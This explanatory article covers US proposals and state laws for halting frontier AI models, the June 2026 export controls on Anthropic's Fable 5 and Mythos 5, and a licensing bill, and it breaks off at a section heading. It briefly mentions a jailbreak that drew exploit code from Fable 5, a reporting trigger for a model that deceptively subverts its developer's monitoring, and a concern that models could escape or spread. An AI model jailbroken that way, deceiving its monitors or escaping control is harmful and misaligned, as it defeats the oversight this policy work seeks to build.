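# US Legislative Proposals to Let Federal Agencies Halt Frontier AI Training or Deployment

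## What a power to halt AI would involve

Since 2023, members of the US Congress, advocacy groups and AI companies have drafted legislation that would let the federal government stop an advanced AI model. Depending on the proposal, officials could forbid a company from training the model, block its release, or order the company to shut it down once it is in use. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026. They cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, though each bill defines frontier models differently. A small number of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models.

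In the context of these bills, a halt power is legal authority to stop a company from training, releasing or continuing to operate a model. What it could achieve depends partly on the wording of the law and partly on where the model is when the company receives the order.

### Stopping a model in practice

A model consists mainly of a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights through training, in which they run enormous quantities of text and other data through the model on thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, adjusting the weights slightly at each step. Lawmakers often identify frontier models by whether their training uses more than a set amount of computing, called a compute threshold. A common threshold is 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations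 a second would need about 3,200 years to reach it, and 20,000 such chips working together would need about two months.

That scale makes training fairly easy to interrupt, because it happens in a few large data centers and engineers can end the run with a command. But developers save copies of the weights during training, so they can resume later from the last copy, which may already be a capable model if the run was far along. An order to stop training would therefore achieve little unless it also specified what the company may do with the saved copies.

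The company's own staff usually get the model first, and they use it to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. The company can stop internal use by shutting down the servers that run the model or revoking access for employees and automated programs. This is technically simple, but people outside the company may not know that the model exists. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A halt power that covered only deployment in this sense would not apply to a model used only inside the company.

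Deployment takes two forms, which differ greatly in how far they can be reversed. With a hosted model, users send requests to servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and the weights never leave those servers. The developer can cut off the service within minutes or gradually. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, large developers would have to keep the technical ability to stop inference (the running of a trained model), cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The bill also lists gentler steps, such as throttling the model's computing power or moving the operations that depend on it to an earlier version. After an emergency order, the developer would have to preserve the weights, so it could restart the model even after a complete shutdown. The harder problem is that shutting down a hosted model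 cuts off everyone who relies on it, including hospitals and software companies that have built their work around it, along with the person who was misusing it.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. An official can order the developer to take down its download page, but the copies on other people's machines, many of them abroad, will keep working. A halt power is therefore mainly useful for these models before publication.

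### The five parts of a halt power

Two bills that would each create a "shutdown authority" can have very little in common. It helps to compare them by which developers the power covers, what triggers it, who holds it, what orders the holder may give, and how those orders can be challenged.

Coverage usually depends on both a compute threshold and the company's size. The three states that regulate frontier developers set the compute threshold at 10^26 operations and reserve most duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The threshold can also be set in dollars, as the AI Kill Switch Act does at $100 million. Because computing gets cheaper, a fixed dollar threshold exempts larger training runs each year, while a threshold in operations stays the same. A revenue test can miss a laboratory that has a dangerous model well before it has many customers.

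The trigger is the fact or finding that must exist before anyone may use the power. It can be something the developer does, such as starting a training run above the threshold, or it can be a bad test result, a prediction of imminent catastrophe, or an event that has already happened. In New York's law, the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. New York requires only a report, but a halt power could use the same wording as its trigger. Unlike the injury trigger, the deception trigger would let an official act before anyone was hurt, but on evidence that the developer could dispute much more easily.

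The holder of the power is the person or body that decides whether the trigger has occurred. Candidates include a cabinet secretary, an existing agency, a new agency and a judge. A cabinet secretary can act within hours but answers to the president, while a judge is independent but has to wait for somebody to bring a case.

A complete stop is the most drastic order the holder of this power could give. Some proposals provide for a corrective order, which requires the developer to fix a stated failing and need not interrupt the model. One argument for including less drastic powers is that an official who can only shut a model down may hesitate to act on a moderate problem.

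Finally, the developer needs some way to contest the order, by asking the agency to reconsider or by going to court. It matters whether the order stays in force during the challenge, because frontier models lose their lead to newer ones within months. A company that wins its appeal after half a year offline may gain little from it.

### An invented case

Suppose a company called Halden has finished a new model. Some of the company's tests suggest the model could guide a person with modest training through making a dangerous virus. Halden believes its safeguards block requests for such help, but government scientists doubt it. To keep the comparison simple, suppose also that any contested decision, by an agency or a court, takes 30 days.

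If the law requires a license, Halden cannot release the model until it submits its evidence and persuades an agency to grant one. The model stays off the market for the 30 days, or indefinitely if the agency never decides, unless Congress has provided that silence counts as approval. A pre-deployment review, in which the government examines a finished model before its release, works the same way only if the reviewers can block the release. If they can only write a report, Halden may release the model whatever they find.

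Now suppose Halden needed no permission and has already released the model as a hosted service. Under an emergency order power, an official has to notice the problem, decide the trigger has occurred and sign an order. The order binds Halden at once, before any hearing or court ruling. The government has to act first, but it doesn't have to persuade anyone outside the executive branch. The burden then falls on Halden, which spends its 30 days offline trying to get the order lifted.

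If the government can act only by injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something), its lawyers must use their evidence to convince a judge that the law allows a halt. Halden's model keeps running for the 30 days. Courts can issue temporary orders much faster than that in urgent cases, so the practical gap between an injunction and an emergency order may be small when the evidence is strong, though it is large when the evidence is doubtful.

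The scientists have the same doubts in all three versions, but the delay affects different people. If the doubts are unfounded, Halden and its customers needlessly lose a month of service under the license or the emergency order. If the doubts are right, the injunction procedure exposes the public to the model for a month. If the government does nothing, the model stays off under the license but stays on under the other two. If Halden had published the weights instead of hosting the model, only a power that applied before release would have made much difference.

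### From a framework to a law

The proposals also differ in how far they have advanced, though news reports often call them all bills. A framework is a statement of principles, sometimes only a page long, with no statutory text to vote on. Model legislation is complete statutory text written by an outside group hoping a member of Congress will adopt it. A discussion draft is text that members of Congress publish for comment before committing to it. An introduced bill has a sponsor and a number, and goes to a committee. It becomes law only if the House and the Senate pass the same text and the president signs it, or if two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto.

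In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to ArcaMax, Obernolte said they wanted comments before formally introducing it. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported that a narrower bill drawn from the draft, the FRONTIER Act, followed seven weeks later. Introduction is still an early step. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by September 17.

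The halt proposals date back to September 2023, when Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published their Bipartisan Framework for a US AI Act. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, released model legislation called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. That December, Mitt Romney and other senators introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act followed on June 4, 2026, the day Roll Call published *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. On July 23, House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) and the FRONTIER Act, listed as H.R. 9925 in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set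 national rules for advanced AI* (2026). AI companies also drafted their own legislation in 2026. In mid-September, Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were still working on an AI bill and had not released its text, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Democrats won control of both chambers on November 3, and by early December Congress had enacted none of these measures.

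All the pending bills are about to expire. The current two-year Congress, the 119th, began on January 3, 2025, as Jacobson noted that day in *The 119th Congress*, and ends in early January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, whatever progress it has made. A sponsor who wants to continue must reintroduce it under a new number and start over in committee. Thune and Klobuchar got an earlier AI bill through committee in the previous Congress, but it lapsed in this way.

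The new Congress will have different leaders and committee chairs. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) put the Democrats at 54 or more seats in the Senate and about 255 in the House, enough to decide which bills get hearings and floor votes. But they would fall short of the 60 Senate votes that most legislation needs to overcome a filibuster, and well short of the 67 senators and 290 representatives needed to override a veto if everyone votes. In September, President Donald Trump dismissed the industry's warnings about AI as a "hoax," Roll Call reported. Unless he changes course, a halt power would need the votes of every Democrat plus around 35 Republicans in the House and 13 in the Senate.

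### What the states have enacted

California, New York and Illinois already regulate frontier developers, but a federal law on the same subject could override their rules, which is known as preemption. All three states require the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish safety information when they release a model, and report serious incidents. Developers must report incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Illinois will also require an annual independent audit from 2028.

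None of the three state laws gives an official the power to stop a model. The main sanction is a fine, which the state attorney general must seek in court. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) caps the fine at $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York's penalties were ten times as high until a 2026 amendment brought the law closer to California's.

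Under New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This resembles a license requirement, but the statement covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contact persons, and neither law provides for refusing it on safety grounds. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. A year of daily penalties comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue that brings a company under the rule. California's law provides for injunctions only to protect employees who face retaliation for reporting dangers. All three laws leave remedies under other statutes intact, so a state attorney general might still be able to ask a court to stop a model under an older law.

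## What the government can already do: the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models

Federal officials have already used existing law to stop frontier models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest models. Within hours, the company shut both down for all users worldwide. The controls lasted 18 days.

This is the best evidence for the view that the government needs no new halt power. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), came close to that view at a House hearing in July. When one congressman doubted that the government could compel the next laboratory to cooperate, Kessler replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread and that developers now know it, S&P Global (2026) reported. He expected the government to write more rules on model releases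 but doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security."

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released the two models on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that could help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations that use it to find and fix software weaknesses.

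Researchers at Amazon, which reportedly invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that they used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government then learned of the researchers' report.

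The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), presents both this account and Anthropic's. Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about, and that the company had received only verbal evidence.

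Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. According to the central sentence, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), Anthropic had to apply for a license until further notice before any "export, re-export, or transfer" of either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. That included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*.

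Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving American citizens and permanent residents, because Lutnick had not ordered a shutdown. But it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone and left its other models running. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that the government would halt essentially every new frontier model if it applied that standard.

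### How Commerce lifted the controls

Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Commerce then relaxed the controls in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. On June 30, he withdrew the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

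The June 30 letter had conditions. Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic also publicly promised the government expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, so the government gained influence over future models.

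People still disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon." Anthropic gave the same task to older and weaker models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that every one could write the same exploit code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives called the threat overstated in an open letter, according to Spencer Fane. Anthropic had a product to defend and Spencer Fane represented a customer that sued over the controls, so neither is neutral.

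The government has offered little evidence for its side. Kessler told the House that Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, and he named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the office that does such evaluations. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." If Anthropic reported their view fairly, it is hard to see why the original safeguards called for an emergency recall.

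### How an export law reached a hosted model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license to send certain goods, software and technology abroad, mainly items with both civilian and military uses. The Export Administration Regulations set out the detailed rules, and willfully violating them is a crime.

Under these rules, an export can happen without anything leaving the country. If a chip company shows controlled designs to a Chinese engineer in its California office, the law treats that as an export to China. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and it is why Lutnick's letter applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

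Commerce usually controls a new item by publishing a rule. It can act much faster with an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a license. BIS has often used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, these letters normally concern specific counterparties, and one covering every foreign national was unprecedented. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but Kessler said they do not have to approve these letters, and no interagency review took place in this case.

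Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examined in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a regulation that lets BIS require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain an item. Those services might well be interested in a model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities. But the regulation covers a list of countries, and Lutnick applied it to everyone, including Canadians. The letter also did not mention the cybersecurity concern that had prompted it.

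The other ground is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Four House members from both parties, including Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, wrote to Lutnick about it on June 18. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), released by Rep. Sam Liccardo's office, asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the section requires and, if not, what authority it had to skip that process. They also asked what would persuade the department to lift the controls, and who would decide.

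A more basic difficulty is whether using a hosted model counts as receiving an export at all. The answer may depend on what Commerce was controlling:

- **The weights.** They fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's users never receive them, so a control on the weights would affect only the foreign employees who work with them.
- **The model's answers.** Rozenshtein suggested that some answers could qualify, since the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include tools for cyberattacks. Lutnick's letter, however, imposed the license requirement on the models and did not identify any such answers.
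- **Access to the running model.** This is what Lutnick restricted, and it has the weakest support in earlier practice. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code.

The best argument for treating access as an export is that access allows distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the argument weak, because the regulations do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner inside the United States as a deemed export, even though engineers can work backwards from the program to something like its source code. The House also seems to have thought that BIS lacked power over remote access to controlled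 technology, since in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would grant that power.

Rozenshtein called the legal authority "plausible," but he wrote that on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Harvard Law Review and Mayer Brown, which could read the letter, were more doubtful.

No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to its lawyers at Spencer Fane. The 2018 Act would also make a future challenge harder, because it exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger would be left mainly with claims that officials went beyond the statute or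 violated the Constitution.

### Two other statutes

Proposals to halt AI under existing law also often mention the Defense Production Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Both give the president broad economic powers, but neither is well suited to halting AI.

The Defense Production Act dates from 1950, and most of its powers lapse unless Congress renews them. Its best-known provision lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense and make companies fill defense orders ahead of other work. Congress wrote the provision to secure supplies that the government needs. Before using it to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to defense, which is quite different from finding that a model is too dangerous to release. An inventive lawyer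 might still argue that the president could use the provision to allocate chips away from a dangerous training run.

The Act is a firmer basis for collecting information. President Joe Biden used it this way in Executive Order 14110 (2023), which directed Commerce to require developers of the largest models to report on their training plans, security measures and safety tests. Biden did not use the Act to block training or release, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

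IEEPA lets the president restrict transactions involving foreign countries or their nationals after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. It suits hosted models better than export law in one respect, because the Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the 1988 Berman Amendment stops the president from using IEEPA to restrict the flow of "informational materials," such as books and films, and a model's answers arguably qualify.

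The existing emergency declaration on information technology does not help much either, because it targets technology coming into the country from foreign adversaries. The Treasury has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter. The Harvard Law Review called IEEPA "even shakier" than the export regulations as a basis for the June order. IEEPA also offers no obvious way to stop a company from serving Americans when no foreign interest is involved.

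### The voluntary arrangements

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models. It lets developers give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release, and officials may help choose partners to receive it early. The order rules out any mandatory license or preclearance, so it gives officials no power to block a release over what they find.

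The administration finished the detailed framework by its August deadline but had not published it as of September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment to internal controls and independent audits. Trump called it "morally binding," but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

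Formally, these arrangements cannot stop anything. But after June, a developer that declines to take part has to consider what else Commerce might do. Kessler himself said that BIS could limit the spread of models whose developers did not follow the order's process. On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released its new models to only a small group of partners at the government's request. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *The Fable Fiasco* that Lutnick's letter amounted to "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed."

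### Did existing law work?

Judged by speed, the export controls clearly worked. Officials got a very widely used model offline in one evening, without a new statute or agency. They then had enough leverage to obtain a stronger safeguard, and they restored Mythos 5 first to organizations that defend critical infrastructure.

BIS could also address some of the complaints about secrecy without Congress. Mayer Brown suggested that once BIS had worked out which technical features concerned it, it could publish a general control under a category that the regulations reserve for newly identified items. Every developer would then know what was controlled, though BIS would still have to show that remote access is an export.

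A month after the shutdown, Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the Department of Homeland Security explicit authority to order such a shutdown. His office said in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that Commerce had been forced to "awkwardly use an export law." Lieu wants the government to be able to stop dangerous models and thinks it needs a law written for that purpose. Anthropic objected to the order but took a similar position, calling for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." The lack of such a process also fed suspicion about the government's motives, because the Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February.

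Lieu's reading fits the facts better. Anthropic complied and the lawsuit ended early, so Commerce never had to defend its theory that access is an export, on which the shutdown depended. Even if the theory is right, export law leaves large gaps. It can keep foreign employees away from a model in training, but it gives Commerce no clear way to stop American staff from finishing the training run or using the model inside the company. The regulations exempt software already widely available to the public, which would probably protect an open-weight model after publication. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. A company with a reliable nationality check could have complied fully with the order while still serving every citizen and permanent resident in the United States, including any who meant to misuse the model.

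## The case for licensing before training

Export law gave the Commerce Department no clear way to stop a training run. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had already asked Congress for a stronger power on May 16, 2023, when he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that his first step in regulating AI would be to create a federal agency. Developers would need a license from the agency for any project "above a certain scale of capabilities," and it could "take that license away," according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* reported that he also wanted developers to test their models before releasing them. Several senators at the hearing supported a new AI agency, including Democrats Richard Durbin and Cory Booker and Republican Lindsey Graham, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

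Four months later the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, made licensing the first item in their bipartisan framework. The text in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models," such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a license, a developer would have to maintain "risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance, and adverse incident reporting programs." The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules.

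Altman spoke plainly about taking licenses away, but the senators' framework doesn't expressly provide for it. A developer that dropped one of the required programs would presumably lose its license. The senators also left open whether a company needed the license before training or only before release. Inside Privacy (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023. The pair didn't introduce their bill until September 2025, and it centers on a testing program at the Energy Department, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

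### Why supporters want a check before training

Supporters of licensing worry most about mistakes that nobody can reverse. The government cannot recall published weights, and a thief can spread stolen ones as widely. A thief could take the weights as soon as they exist, which may be months before release, and the company's own staff will probably be using the model before release as well. If officials first examine a model shortly before its release, the public has already been exposed to the risks of theft and internal use.

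Supporters also doubt that developers will be careful enough on their own. In the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), executive director Jason Green-Lowe argued that companies "lack the right incentives to address this risk fully." A developer keeps the profits from releasing a model early, but most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Even a well-run company may therefore take more risk than the public would accept, especially if it expects a competitor to release a similar model soon.

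Other industries already work under this kind of rule. A manufacturer has to show the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, so the agency can keep a drug off the market without proving that it is dangerous. Regulation scholars call this approval regulation, and *Certified Safe* (2024) set out a version of it for frontier AI.

The comparison with drug approval fits the release of a model much better than its training. A drug company brings trial results to the regulator, but before training, an AI developer has no model to test and can offer only a forecast. Developers can often predict how much a model's average error will fall as they add computing power, but they are much less able to predict when a particular dangerous ability will appear. The case for licensing before training therefore depends on whether officials can judge an application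 from a forecast and a commitment to stop if the forecast proves wrong.

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the powers that agencies already had and concluded that a comprehensive regime for tracking and licensing frontier models would "almost certainly require new legislation."

### The Responsible Advanced AI Act

The Center for AI Policy released its draft of such a law in April 2024. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed it section by section in *RTFB* and was broadly sympathetic but critical of many details.

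The Act would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by an Administrator whom the president would appoint with the Senate's consent. Its senior officials could not own AI-related stocks or have worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. To compete for technical staff, the agency could hire faster than usual and pay up to 150% of base salary in many jobs.

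The agency would sort AI systems by how dangerous they might be:

| Level of concern | Starting definition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Less than 10^24 operations in the final training run | None |
| Medium | At least 10^24 operations, without meeting the definition of a higher level | Register the training plan in advance, test the system every month, and stop training if it scores 80% on any listed benchmark |
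| High | Has a capability that could pose major security risks, or is at or very near the frontier | Obtain permits |
| Extremely high | The agency must write a definition within 12 months of passage | The agency must set deployment requirements within 30 months |

The compute threshold of 10^24 operations is a hundredth of the one in the three state laws. A cluster of 20,000 chips that needed two months to reach 10^26 operations would pass 10^24 in about 14 hours. Mowshowitz thought the threshold was too low. But crossing it would not by itself require a developer to get a permit, because the higher levels depend mainly on what a system can do, except that a frontier system counts as high concern even if nobody has found a dangerous ability in it. The drafters considered such systems "not yet fully understood."

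For the extremely high level, the agency would consider factors such as whether a mathematical proof shows the system will reliably behave as intended, and whether the system is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction. Mowshowitz expected no system dangerous enough to reach this level could meet such standards with current methods. If that is right, the top level amounts to a ban until safety research improves.

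A developer of a high-concern system would need four permits: one for its hardware, one to train the system, one to possess the weights and one for deployment. A company would need a new hardware permit if it substantially expanded its data center, and a new training permit if it wanted to add features missing from its training application. Builders of specialized tools, such as weather models and fraud detectors, could use a fast-track form of less than two pages.

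Under the Act, reviewers would score each permit application against criteria that the agency writes and revises at least once a year, and refuse any that scored too low. Scores would reflect the applicant's insurance, its plans for detecting and reporting incidents, its record in forecasting what its systems can do, and its reputation. The agency could therefore refuse a company that had met every technical requirement if officials didn't trust it to carry out its plans. Mowshowitz saw why a safety agency might want that discretion, but feared that officials would use it to shut out newcomers or companies the administration disliked.

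The agency would also track high-performance AI chips, because a company that could secretly assemble a large cluster could train without a permit. Neil Chilson, a critic of the Act who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, called this a registry in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. He wrote that anyone who sold, received or transported a single covered chip without the right form would commit a crime. Tracking works only while frontier training needs large concentrations of specialized chips. Jules Robins, another reader whom Mowshowitz quoted, worried that developers would learn to spread a training run across scattered machines. Mowshowitz thought that for some time this would remain too inefficient for the most dangerous models.

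### Halden applies for its permits

Halden, the invented company from the first section, now wants to train a much larger successor to its model. The new model would be at the frontier, so it counts as high concern before Halden has trained it.

Halden first explains how it will protect its data center against hackers and physical theft, and how it will check the identity of anyone who rents computing power there.

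To get the training permit, Halden has to describe the most capable system it intends to build and explain why that system would be safe. It also has to explain how it expects the model's abilities to develop during training, set a maximum compute budget and a schedule, and show how it would keep the model from escaping during the run. Most importantly, it needs a plan for what to do if the model departs from those expectations, including when to halt training and how to inform the government.

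Three human "AI Judges" review the application with help from private technical evaluators. The agency picks the judges at random, and they have 60 days to decide. They can attach conditions, such as an outside audit or a limit on computing power, and they can require Halden to buy insurance. In this case they approve the run on condition that Halden follows its own plan for halting.

If the panel had refused, Halden could have appealed to a standing board, which can consider a case afresh, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz objected to giving the company these extra chances. Criminal courts give defendants several chances because the worst error there is convicting an innocent person, Mowshowitz argued, whereas the worst error in licensing is approving a dangerous model. The draft has one counterweight, which Robins praised. It gives a second agency official legal standing to challenge an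 Administrator who is not cautious enough.

Training after being refused a permit would be a felony, as would knowingly breaking a permit's conditions, and Mowshowitz put the prison term at 10 to 25 years. Using or improving a frontier model without applying for a permit would be only a misdemeanor, with a sentence of six months to a year. Mowshowitz pointed out that a company that expects to be refused therefore has a reason not to apply.

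Three months into the run, the model is finding software vulnerabilities far better than Halden had forecast. Halden's permit requires it to stop training and tell the agency. The other designs would not stop the run at this point, because a review before release would come months later and the export controls of June 2026 reached only models that Anthropic had already finished. But the license works only if Halden notices the change and reports it. The Act leaves more to the company's own plan for the more dangerous systems than for medium-concern ones, which must be tested monthly and whose training must stop at a set benchmark score.

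If the agency accepts Halden's new safeguards and the run finishes, Halden then needs a permit to keep the weights and another to offer the final version to a stated group of users. To get the second, it must give evidence that the model behaves as intended and show how it would monitor the model and shut it down if necessary. The reviewers also consider whether the model could spread on its own, speed up AI research or help someone build a biological weapon. If Halden had to apply for the four permits one after another, and each panel took its full 60 days, it would wait eight months.

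Halden would have little chance of getting permission to publish the weights instead. The Act requires reviewers to weigh the benefits of open models fairly and forbids them to reject such models automatically. But a company cannot monitor or shut down copies on other people's computers, and by Mowshowitz's count, an open-weight model could not meet five of the eight original deployment criteria.

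Some weeks after the release, criminals use Halden's hosted model to break into several water utilities, and officials expect more attacks. The president declares an emergency under section 16 of the Act, and the government suspends Halden's deployment permit, so Halden has to take the model offline. If its managers ignored the order when they were able to comply, they would commit a felony.

### How long could an emergency last?

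Section 16 lets the president declare an emergency over a national security risk involving AI. The declaration can last up to a year, and only Congress can extend it beyond that. During the emergency, the government can suspend permits, require new safety measures, seize weights, restrict access to hardware, or impose a moratorium on the whole frontier industry. The Administrator can also take any other action, consistent with the rest of the Act, that he or she thinks necessary against an imminent major security risk. According to Chilson, officials could also destroy hardware and software, post guards at data centers, and call on the FBI and federal marshals.

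Chilson claimed that the Administrator could shut down the entire frontier industry for six months "on his own authority." In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* (July 2024), Green-Lowe accused him of inflating the figure, writing that the powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval.

Both men were describing what the Administrator could do before the president acts, not the president's own declaration. Mowshowitz's summary of section 16 gives limits for the president's declaration but no period for the Administrator, so it doesn't settle whether that period is two months or six. Green-Lowe is probably more reliable, because his organization wrote the draft and he specified that the emergency would end if the president did not approve it. Both numbers may also come from the draft, since an order that could run for six months but lapsed after two without presidential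 approval would fit both accounts. In that case, Chilson left out the most important condition, the president's approval.

Even if Green-Lowe is right, one unelected official could stop the whole industry for two months. A president who agreed could keep it stopped for up to a year without asking Congress. Neither man mentioned the one-year limit, although it is a better measure of a developer's exposure than either of their figures.

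Green-Lowe also disputed two of Chilson's other claims, and the draft fully supports neither side on either one. Chilson wrote that the agency would govern systems as harmless as weather forecasting, and Green-Lowe replied that the Act explicitly exempts them. The draft lists weather models for the fast-track form, which is a light burden but not an exemption. Chilson also said that open-source projects would have to verify and track all their users. Green-Lowe called this false and pointed out that such projects would pay no application fees, but a fee waiver does not address tracking. The criteria for a weights permit include knowing customers' real identities, so Chilson's claim had some basis, at least for high-concern models.

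Mowshowitz disliked emergency powers but saw no good alternative. He argued that a president who believed an AI system was about to cause a catastrophe would try to stop it whatever the law said, so it would be better to have rules in advance. The export controls on Anthropic's models support that view. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter set no end date for the controls, and its legal basis was doubtful. The Center's draft would have set a time limit and given Congress a role, but it would also have let the government do far more than Lutnick, who restricted two models from one company.

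### The Gladstone plan and the 2025 redraft

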